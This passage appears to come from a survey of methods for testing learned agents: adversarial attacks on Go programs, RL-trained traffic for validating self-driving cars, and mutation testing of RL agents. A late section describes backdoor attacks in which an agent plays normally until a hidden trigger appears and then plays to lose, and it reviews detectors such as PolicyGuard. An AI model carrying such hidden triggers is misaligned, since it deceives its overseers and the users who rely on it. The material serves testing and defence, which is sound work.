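*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) supports the explanation based on self-play. It compares the results of self-play games with the correct results given by an oracle. In some positions, the player who should lose wins because the opponent misses a winning move. The network then learns from that result that the position was good for the winner. Self-play can therefore reinforce a program's misjudgement as long as both sides share it.

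*Search-contempt* (2025) presents a chess program that looks for such positions during training. Ordinary self-play avoids moves that the search rejects, so the network may never learn from the positions those moves lead to. The modified search acts as an adversary by deliberately visiting positions that the network badly misjudges, so that the next round of training may correct those errors. The paper doesn't show whether this would remove KataGo's ring weakness.

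An adversary doesn't always need to learn a whole strategy. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests networks that continue a board game by predicting the next move. At each turn, one of its adversaries tries the available legal moves and picks the one after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. The oracle is unusually clear, because the network could have avoided the failure if any legal reply existed. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which needs no trained opponent and searches for game settings that expose a team's mistakes. It uses the same family of methods as MAP-Elites, so it also looks for varied failures.

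The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. The published win rates may not apply to the stronger networks released since, including one from March 2026. In July 2026, the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match with a two-stone head start, as reported in ifeng's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In the deciding game, Shin avoided fights and built up solid territory. The match is evidence about KataGo's general strength when it gives a two-stone head start and must move within 20 seconds, not about a particular failure region.

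### Traffic that turns dangerous at critical moments

Measuring how often a self-driving car would crash in ordinary traffic is slow because crashes are rare. The average US driver has about 1.9 crashes per million miles, and showing that a self-driving car is as safe takes hundreds of millions of miles of testing. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues (not the team behind ROCAS) trained simulated traffic to produce crashes much more often and then corrected for the difference.

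Most of the simulated cars follow a model of human driving based on recordings from real roads. Ten times a second, the model gives each car a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres: changing lanes to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration. A formula estimates the danger of a crash within the next second and selects one car and one dangerous move, such as cutting in. When the situation becomes dangerous, a neural network sets the probability that the selected car makes that move, while the other cars continue to drive normally.

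Training this network is difficult because most moments in traffic have nothing to do with a crash. Feng and colleagues call a state *uncritical* if no action by the surrounding traffic would change the expected result:

v(s) = q(s, a) for every action a

In a test that only counts crashes, q(s, a) is the chance of a crash after the traffic takes action a in state s, and v(s) is the average of these chances over the actions the traffic might take. A state is critical if the other cars' decisions affect that chance, even if the tested car has no good choice left. An empty road is uncritical, and so is the moment before a crash that nothing can prevent. Pranger and colleagues measured the importance of a state in a similar way, but for the decisions of the agent under test.

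*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines critical states more broadly, as those where the predicted chance of a crash is above zero. This includes states just before an unavoidable crash.

Learning only from critical moments helps because it removes noise from training. After a run, a reinforcement learning program makes the actions in it more or less likely according to the final reward. Suppose a run has 400 steps and the traffic's actions matter in only three of them. The adjustments for the other 397 steps cancel out over a very large number of runs, but over a limited number they add noise that can hide the useful signal. Feng and colleagues prove that leaving out the uncritical steps doesn't change the average adjustment and never increases the variance of the adjustments. If 1% of steps are critical, the variance falls to at most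 1% of its earlier value, provided that the adjustments vary about equally in critical and uncritical states, an assumption they consider valid early in training.

One test used a network that controlled the eight cars nearest to the tested car and received 20 points for each crash. A filter removed 99.3% of the steps from the training data, leaving only the critical ones. The network made no progress when trained on all the data, but it learned to cause crashes when trained on the critical steps alone. In one crash, a car cuts in and forces the tested car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changes lanes and causes the crash. Training connects these two moves directly and skips the 28 steps between them. The filter has to keep every step that matters, because the network can't learn from steps the filter removes.

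### From staged crashes to a natural crash rate

A crash rate from this traffic would be far too high, so Feng and colleagues use *importance sampling*, which gives each staged crash a weight according to how likely the same run would be in natural traffic. Uesato and colleagues did this for starting configurations, and here it applies to every manoeuvre during the run. If pₖ is the natural probability of the manoeuvres at step k and qₖ is their probability in the test:

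weight of a run = (p₁ / q₁) × (p₂ / q₂) × (p₃ / q₃) × …

estimated crash rate = sum of the weights of all crashes / number of runs

Steps where the traffic behaves naturally contribute a factor of 1, so only the moments when the network intervenes affect the weight.

Suppose each run has one dangerous moment, when another car could cut in. The car cuts in once in 10,000 runs in natural traffic, but once in ten in the test. Each run with a cut-in therefore has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. If 1,000 test runs include 100 cut-ins and 50 of these end in a crash, the crash rate in the test is 5%. The estimated natural rate is 50 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.00005, or one crash in 20,000 runs. This is correct if cut-ins cause all the crashes, because one natural run in 10,000 has a cut-in and half of those crash. A thousand natural runs would most likely include no crash.

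The estimate is less reliable for crashes that the adversary doesn't stage. A run without a cut-in has a weight of 0.9999 / 0.9 = 1.11. A single crash in such a run would add more than 20 times as much to the estimate as the other 50 crashes together. If no such crash happened in the 1,000 runs, the estimate would leave out that kind of crash. Importance sampling is correct on average as long as every possible crash has some chance of occurring in the test, but a badly chosen adversary can still make a small test misleading. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes how to reduce this risk by combining several test distributions so that each of the most likely types of crash gets enough runs.

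Feng and colleagues had a related problem during training. Their reward penalises crashes that have large weights, because these make the estimate erratic. When the network learned from runs it controlled, it could escape the penalty by avoiding crashes that were hard to estimate, and the final test then underestimated the crash rate. They solved this by collecting the training runs with a fixed policy that made the dangerous move with a probability of 1%.

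On a two-lane highway, the trained traffic caused a crash in about 1 of every 310 runs, compared with 1 in 6.3 million in natural traffic. On average, each of these crashes therefore counted as about 1/20,000 of a natural crash. The table shows how many tests each method needed to reach an error margin of 30% of the crash rate.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
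| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The weighted results agreed with natural traffic within the precision of the tests. That precision is limited for individual types of crash, because 234 million natural runs at this crash rate produce only about 37 crashes. The speed-ups are based only on the number of tests and exclude the computation used to train the traffic on 500 processor cores. That computation is easier to justify if a developer can reuse the traffic, and the same trained traffic did work for a second driving program, with a speed-up of about 1,000.

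The two figures for the real car aren't comparable with the others. Feng and colleagues put a physical car on a test track with virtual traffic around it, but they simplified the model of human driving to make the experiment practical. The car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio instead of detecting them with its own sensors, so the test could reveal bad decisions but not a failure to notice another vehicle. More generally, the weights can correct for the adversary's behaviour only if the model of natural traffic is accurate, and this model leaves out weather.

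### Crashes that no driver could avoid

In another crash caused by the eight-car adversary, one car cut in front of the tested car, a second moved over from the left and a third accelerated from behind on the right. They boxed the tested car in until it crashed. A driver might have been unable to avoid the crash. Gleave and colleagues chose competitive games partly to avoid this problem, because in a cooperative activity such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable.

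Importance weights keep unavoidable crashes in the crash rate, but give the encirclement a very small weight because three drivers rarely behave like that at once. It belongs in the rate because the passengers would be hurt whoever was to blame. An engineer looking for faults in the car needs instead the rate of crashes that a better driver would have avoided.

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second when another car cuts in ahead at a steady 15, and there is no room to swerve. The tested car takes half a second to react, closing the gap by 5 metres. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it closes another 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 metres before the speeds match, so it crashes if the initial gap is less than 17.5 metres. A better driver who reacts equally fast but brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the most the tyres allow in this example, needs only 5 + 6.25 = 11.25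 metres. The tested car is therefore at fault for crashes with initial gaps between 11.25 and 17.5 metres. An adversary rewarded only for crashes gets the same reward for a gap of 5 metres, where even the better driver would crash.

Testers can deal with this in three ways:

- **Limit the traffic to realistic behaviour.** If real drivers almost never cut in with less than 12 metres to spare, this limit removes the unavoidable crashes. If they sometimes do, those crashes are realistic and remain in the results. A limit of 18 metres would hide the car's fault completely.
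- **Apply traffic rules.** A rule might blame any driver who cuts in with less than 20 metres to spare. It would excuse the tested car in every one of these crashes, including those that better braking would have prevented. Rules are useful for settling legal responsibility, but a car can obey them all and still drive badly.
- **Check whether another policy survives.** The better driver avoids the crash with a gap of 15 metres but not with a gap of 8. Only a success settles whether a crash was avoidable.

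The last check fits the question of fault best, but it is harder to carry out when the opponent reacts. If the tester replays the other cars' recorded movements, the new driver may be somewhere else when they arrive. If the other cars react to the new driver, that driver faces a different attack. A fair comparison could start shortly before the crash and test the new driver against both replayed and reacting cars. As in ROCAS, staying parked doesn't count as a solution.

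A tester can also reward the adversary only when the tested car crashes and a reference driver in the same situation doesn't. This would steer the adversary toward gaps between 11.25 and 17.5 metres. The results would depend on the reference driver, since the adversary would miss any weakness that both drivers share. Adaptive stress testing used a similar idea to compare two collision-avoidance systems for aircraft.

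Researchers are still developing traffic with learned behavior. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) applies adversarial policies to rare driving situations. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learning-based methods can expose failures. It also proposes training with maps of the risk around a car, which would provide a more frequent signal than crashes alone.

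Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, presents dense reinforcement learning as a way to make vehicle testing much cheaper. In a Tsinghua University article, Feng hopes that manufacturers, governments and insurers will use this type of research to decide whether self-driving cars are ready for the road. This hope doesn't show that driving companies rely on such tests. These users would need different results. An insurer needs the total crash rate because it has to pay for some crashes that the car could not have avoided, while a manufacturer trying to improve the car needs to know which crashes a better driver would have prevented.

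## Planting faults to measure the testers

Two search methods may each find 50 crashes of the same driving agent with no crash in common, so the count doesn't show which method tested the agent better. Counting novel or varied failures doesn't show this either, because nobody knows how many faults the agent has. Mutation testing avoids the problem by planting known faults in copies of the agent. If one method detects eight of ten planted faults and another detects three, the tester can compare them by those scores instead of by the failures each happened to find.

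In ordinary software, a tool plants a fault by changing a line of code. An agent's behaviour comes from training, so μPRL and an older tool, RLMutation, change the training instead. Each mutant is a new agent trained with a mistake in its set-up.

### Collecting real mistakes

To plant the kinds of fault that developers really make, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *μPRL*, collected 1,667 posts from question-and-answer sites and 1,120 bug reports and code changes from GitHub. Two people labelled each one. Their agreement was 0.546 at first, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.926 after they discussed the conflicts. This work produced a list of 48 types of fault, such as stopping training too early or wrongly marking the end of an episode.

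The researchers derived 15 *mutation operators*, which are rules for planting a type of fault, from this list and implemented eight. Most of the others need custom code for each task. For example, the code for making rewards rarer depends on how the task calculates them. The eight implemented operators each change a number in the training settings. One shortens the training, and another changes the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones.

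### Deciding whether a test notices the mutant

Two agents trained with the same settings can turn out quite differently because training is partly random. μPRL therefore trains ten original agents, each with a different random seed. For each operator, it picks five faulty settings and trains ten mutants with each, reusing the same ten seeds. This gives ten pairs per setting, and the mutant in each pair trains on the same sequence of starting configurations as its original.

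The method under evaluation supplies the tests, and both agents in a pair run them. μPRL then uses *Fisher's exact test* to calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Suppose the original fails 5 of 100 tests and the mutant fails 15. If the two agents were equally reliable, the 20 failures would split at least as unevenly as 5 to 15 in 3.2% of cases. μPRL counts a mutant as detected if this figure is below 5%.

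| Tests per agent | Original fails | Mutant fails | Chance of such a split | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 15 | 3.2% | yes |
| 100 | 5 | 14 | 5.1% | no |
| 50 | 2 | 8 | 9.2% | no |
| 100 | 0 | 6 | 2.9% | yes |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% | no |

A single failure can change whether a mutant counts as detected, and with half as many tests, a larger difference can go undetected. The last row shows a problem for comparing search methods. μPRL lets a method choose separate tests for each agent, so a very good search might find 100 failing configurations for the original and another 100 for the mutant. The search would not count as detecting the mutant, even though no method could have found more failures.

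μPRL ignores any pair in which the original fails more often than its mutant. If this happens in two of the ten pairs, and the method detects the mutant in five of the other eight, its *killing rate* is 5/8, or 0.63. The mutation score is the average killing rate over the operators and their settings.

Before calculating the score, μPRL replays all agents on the training configurations and removes two kinds of mutant. If the replay detects the mutant in fewer than half of the pairs, μPRL treats the setting as likely equivalent to the original. If the mutants fail in more than 90% of the configurations where their originals succeed, the fault is trivial, because almost any test would expose it.

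Fisher's test compares two particular agents, so it can't show that the planted fault caused the difference between them. Two training runs that share a seed soon diverge. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes planting faults in the data that pass between the simulator and the training program. In 888 of 900 runs, the final network differed from the fault-free network trained from the same seed. But among 255 runs of a pendulum task with normal-looking learning curves, only five agents scored far below the fault-free ones, and those five may just have had unlucky seeds. A fault can therefore change the network almost every time without clearly making the agent worse, so μPRL needs ten pairs rather than one.

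### Weak tests and strong tests

Thomas and colleagues built a good test generator and a weak one to check whether the mutation score can tell them apart. The weak generator runs the original agent on 200 random configurations and keeps the 50 in which the agent stayed furthest from failing. In CartPole, those are the runs where the pole and cart stayed well within their limits.

The strong generator works much like Indago, whose developers, Biagiola and Tonella, also worked on μPRL. For each selected faulty setting, the generator trains a surrogate and produces 100 tests. It chooses each test from 500 random candidates, taking the one the surrogate predicts is most likely to make the agent fail.

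The researchers compare the two mutation scores with a measure they call *sensitivity*:

sensitivity = (strong score − weak score) / strong score

If the weak generator scores higher, the sensitivity is set to zero. One mutation operator changes how long the agent acts at random before it starts learning. In CartPole, the weak generator scored 0.50 on this fault and the strong one 0.75, so the sensitivity was (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.75 = 0.33.

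The table shows averages over the operators for each task and training algorithm. The sensitivities are averages too, so they don't follow exactly from the two scores beside them.

| Task | Algorithm | Weak score | Strong score | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | DQN | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| CartPole | PPO | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| LunarLander | DQN | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
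| Parking | SAC | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Parking | TQC | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Humanoid | SAC | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Humanoid | TQC | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The two generators did about equally well in CartPole, because the DQN agent was so poor that even easy tests exposed its mutants, and the PPO agent was so robust that only 10% of the faulty settings made a measurable difference. The strong generator was clearly better in LunarLander and Parking.

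The Humanoid results are much weaker than their sensitivities suggest. With SAC, the sensitivity is 1.00 because the weak generator detected nothing, but the strong one detected only about one mutant in six. With TQC, the sensitivity of 0.50 comes from a single operator, whose killing rates were 0.20 and 0.10, a difference of about one pair in ten.

The comparison was also very uneven. The weak generator by design used only the easiest quarter of its configurations and had half as many tests, while the strong one could learn about each faulty setting in advance. Any reasonable measure should distinguish them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mutation score could separate two serious search methods, such as Indago and MDPFuzz.

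Thomas and colleagues repeated the comparison with the published mutants from RLMutation, and the sensitivity never exceeded 0.04. Even the weak generator detected between 83% and 100% of those mutants, which left little room for the strong one to do better. For LunarLander with DQN, the weak generator scored 1.00 and the strong one 0.82, a reversal that the formula records as zero. For each set of mutants, they applied the detection rule of the tool that produced it, so part of the difference in sensitivity between the sets may come from the rules rather than the faults.

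### Faults that the normal task hides

RLMutation comes from Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*. Its 11 operators include coding mistakes, such as a wrong formula for the training error, and disturbances, such as noise in the reward. The researchers trained 20 agents for every combination of task, algorithm and fault, then applied three rules for detection to the same agents:

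- **Reward ratio**: at least 80% of the mutants earn less than 90% of their original's reward.
- **Reward distribution**: the rewards of the 20 mutants differ significantly from those of the 20 originals.
- **Distance**: the mutants differ from the originals more than the originals differ from each other.

The reward ratio rule detected 44 of 68 combinations, the reward distribution rule 49 and the distance rule 57. Mutation scores from studies that use different rules are therefore not comparable, even if the agents and faults are identical.

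Tambon and colleagues also changed the physics of the tasks. They varied the masses of the cart and pole in CartPole, and the gravity and side-engine power in LunarLander. They moved each setting as far from normal as they could without significantly changing the healthy agents' rewards. A healthy agent still performs normally under these settings, but a less robust mutant may not.

Some faults appeared only after these changes. In one LunarLander experiment, the mutants used a different *activation function*, the formula each artificial neuron uses to turn its input into an output. They looked as good as the originals in the normal task, but four of eight test environments, generally those with weaker gravity, exposed them. In CartPole, PPO agents trained with noisy rewards also passed in the normal task, but three of four test environments revealed the fault. Tests that vary only the starting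 configuration, as μPRL's do, may miss such weaknesses. How much these weaknesses matter depends on whether conditions will change in use, as they do for a robot that carries loads of different weights.

The researchers then combined faults in pairs. They counted 6 of 12 combined mutants as harder to detect than their parts using the reward distribution, and 16 of 23 using the distance rule. Their definition is lenient because it compares the number of environments that expose the combination with the number that expose either part. Suppose environments 1, 2 and 3 expose one fault and environment 4 exposes the other. A combination exposed by environments 1, 2 and 3 counts as harder to detect because three is less than four, even though it is as easy to detect as the first fault alone. Only two combinations met a stricter definition, under which every environment that exposes the combination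 must also expose each fault on its own.

### A worse agent or a fault in one place

A mistake in the training settings can affect the agent everywhere. An agent that stopped training too early may steer slightly worse on every road, and difficult tests can reveal this without finding any particular failure region. A high mutation score therefore shows that a method can detect when an agent has become worse, but not that it can find where the agent fails.

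A local fault would be a better test of a search method. Suppose a mutant is identical to the original except that it always fails from a small region containing 1% of all starting configurations. If the original fails in 5% of random tests, the mutant will fail in about 6%. Running 100 random tests will almost never reveal this difference, but a search that finds the region will reveal it easily.

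However, μPRL may discard such a mutant before the comparison begins. If the original never fails on the training configurations, the mutant must fail at least six times for Fisher's test to distinguish the two. A fault that appears in 1 of 10,000 episodes would take about 60,000 training episodes to cause six failures. With fewer episodes, the mutant will probably look equivalent to the original. The filter therefore tends to remove the rare, local faults that search methods are supposed to find.

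Some of μPRL's mutants may well have local faults, but Thomas and colleagues didn't map where each mutant fails. To measure whether a method locates a fault correctly, the tester has to choose the fault's location in advance. Morán and colleagues did this in CartPole, but the penalty they planted changed both the scoring and the agent.

### The price of retraining

Planting faults through training also takes a long time. Thomas and colleagues trained about 1,700 mutants. Only four or five of the eight operators apply to any one algorithm, so a tester with a single agent would need 200 to 250 mutants and ten originals. If each training run takes a day, that is at least seven months on one machine. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from the Test* that retraining a large system can take weeks or months.

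He and colleagues avoid further simulation by training a rival agent from recordings of the tests. Their program, Delta, then reports every starting state from which the rival earns more reward than the agent under test. Across five tasks, it found an average of 2,518 such states per task. These show where the agent could improve, but the rival can't serve as a mutant for scoring a search method because it isn't a copy of the agent with a known fault.

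Planting the fault after training takes much less compute. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) proposes altering the messages between parts of the driving software. For example, a mutant could hide an obstacle from the part that plans the route, but only between the second and third seconds of a run. A test "weakly" kills this mutant if the steering or speed changes without affecting safety. It "strongly" kills the mutant if the car breaks a safety rule that the unaltered software would have kept.

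Because the tester chooses when the fault acts, such mutants could also help check methods that look for the decisive step. Shin's paper is a proposal without experiments, and it notes that driving simulators can give different results from one run to the next, and that this variation may look like a detected fault.

*AgentAssay* (2026) presents a similar approach for language-model agents, creating mutants by changing the prompt, tools, model or context. A tool can make many of these mutants without training anything. Some changes, such as replacing "summarize" with "condense" in an instruction, should make no difference, so good tests should not flag them.

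### Faults that act only while overtaking

In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019), Hawkins and Alexander planted seven faults in a simple driving program. The program's rules were written by hand, so the researchers could switch each fault on or off exactly. Five could act during ordinary driving, for example by halving the distance at which the car detects road markings. The other two acted only while the car was overtaking.

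To vary the road maps, one testing method sorted them into 216 types, using distances such as how far the car's start was from its target, and ran a map only if it was the first of its type. With the same computing time, this method covered about 80% of the types, while random testing covered 36%.

Both methods exposed all seven faults, so counting detected faults would not have distinguished them. However, the varied maps exposed each fault in a larger share of runs. As expected, the advantage was largest for faults limited to one situation. It was 16 percentage points for the two overtaking faults and 3 to 6 for the five ordinary faults. The varied maps had longer routes, which gave the car more chances to overtake.

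These numbers are less reliable than they look, because about a third of runs included an accident even with no fault planted. A method got credit for finding a fault if the fault was active and the run had an accident, whether or not the fault caused the accident. Hawkins and Alexander could repeat any run exactly, so rerunning each map without the fault would have shown which accidents the fault caused. They suggest using a more mature driving program, which would have fewer accidents of its own.

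*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a similar study at junctions in the CARLA driving simulator, with three planted faults. The fault that appeared most often changed the level of confidence required for the software to register an object. That fault can act wherever there is an object, so it tests whether a method can detect a generally worse driver more than whether it can locate a particular failure region.

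Where faults are planted can decide which testing method performs best. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares sampling scenarios at random from normal driving with dividing the tests equally between types of scenario. Suppose there are 1,000 tests and 20 types of scenario, and the fault affects only one type. Equal division gives that type 50 tests. Random sampling gives it about ten if it makes up 1% of normal driving, and about 100 if it makes up 10%. Planting faults only in rare situations therefore favours methods that seek out such situations, so a fair comparison needs faults in both common and rare ones.

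### Hidden triggers as known faults

Security researchers already plant local faults in trained agents. In a *backdoor attack*, an agent plays normally until it meets a hidden trigger, then plays to lose. The trigger may be a small pattern on the screen or a particular series of moves by an opponent. Because the researchers know which steps contain the trigger, they can check whether a fault-localization method finds those steps.

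In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) tested this in seven games. Their method learns an agent's normal behavior from 20,000 episodes without the trigger, then flags steps where the combination of state and action looks unfamiliar. In one version of the experiment, the agent learned the backdoor during training. In the other, the researchers joined two policies with an "if" statement, so that the losing policy took over whenever the trigger appeared.

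With the "if" statement, PolicyGuard's average ROC-AUC was 0.868 for screen patterns and 0.878 for opponents' moves. Four other methods scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. One of them, STRIP, scored 0.482, compared with 0.900 on learned backdoors. A method can therefore be very good at finding one kind of planted fault and useless for another, even when both make the agent fail in the same situations.

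These scores come from a sample split evenly between normal agents and agents with a backdoor, but triggers would be rare in use. Against a newer attack on the game Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10% of normal ones. If one step in 1,000 contained a trigger, it would raise about 130 false alarms for each correct one.

PolicyGuard also waits for the trigger to appear instead of searching for it. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) is closer to the methods in earlier sections because it searches for moves by an opponent that make the agent fail. In several games, it found moves that were close to the planted ones but not always identical. The paper also checked that these moves weren't ordinary adversarial policies, like the blocker that wins by lying down. Without this check, a method could get credit for finding the planted fault when it had found a natural weakness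 instead. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) reports that another method, SHINE, can accurately reconstruct patterns on the screen but has difficulty with sequences of moves.

Triggers differ from natural failure regions in ways that could mislead a tester. They are deliberately unusual, which helps a method that looks for unfamiliar steps, whereas an agent's own mistakes may occur in states that look ordinary. A trigger may also produce no near misses, because the agent plays normally until the whole pattern is present. A search guided by falling rewards or small safety margins would then have no signal to follow.

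### Using an overridden action to compare searches

A tester could use the same "if" statement to plant a more natural fault for comparing search methods. In CartPole, for example, it could force the agent to push left whenever the pole leans between three and five degrees to the right and is swinging further right. This needs no retraining, and the tester can change the size of the region to make the fault easier or harder to find. Pouget and colleagues also replaced individual actions, but they did so at random, to rank states by importance.

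For each failure a search finds, the tester runs the original agent from the same start. If the simulator behaves the same way each time and the original agent succeeds, the override caused the failure and the failure was avoidable. The tester can also restore the original action at one overridden step at a time. The decisive step is the earliest one where restoring the original action prevents the failure.

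Suppose one search finds 60 failures, and the original agent also fails from 56 of those starts. A second search finds 20, and the original agent fails from five of those. Only four of the first search's failures came from the planted fault, compared with 15 of the second's. This doesn't make the second search better in general, since the first search's other 56 failures are weaknesses of the original agent that its developers would probably want to know about. To compare the searches more generally, the tester would have to repeat the test with faults in many different regions.

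An override also has a sharp boundary, whereas a network's own mistakes may develop gradually from one state to the next, so a search could do well on one kind of fault and badly on the other. Pearson and colleagues found that, in ordinary software, rankings based on planted faults often disappeared on real ones. A tester should therefore also compare the searches on faults that arose in training and whose source is already known.
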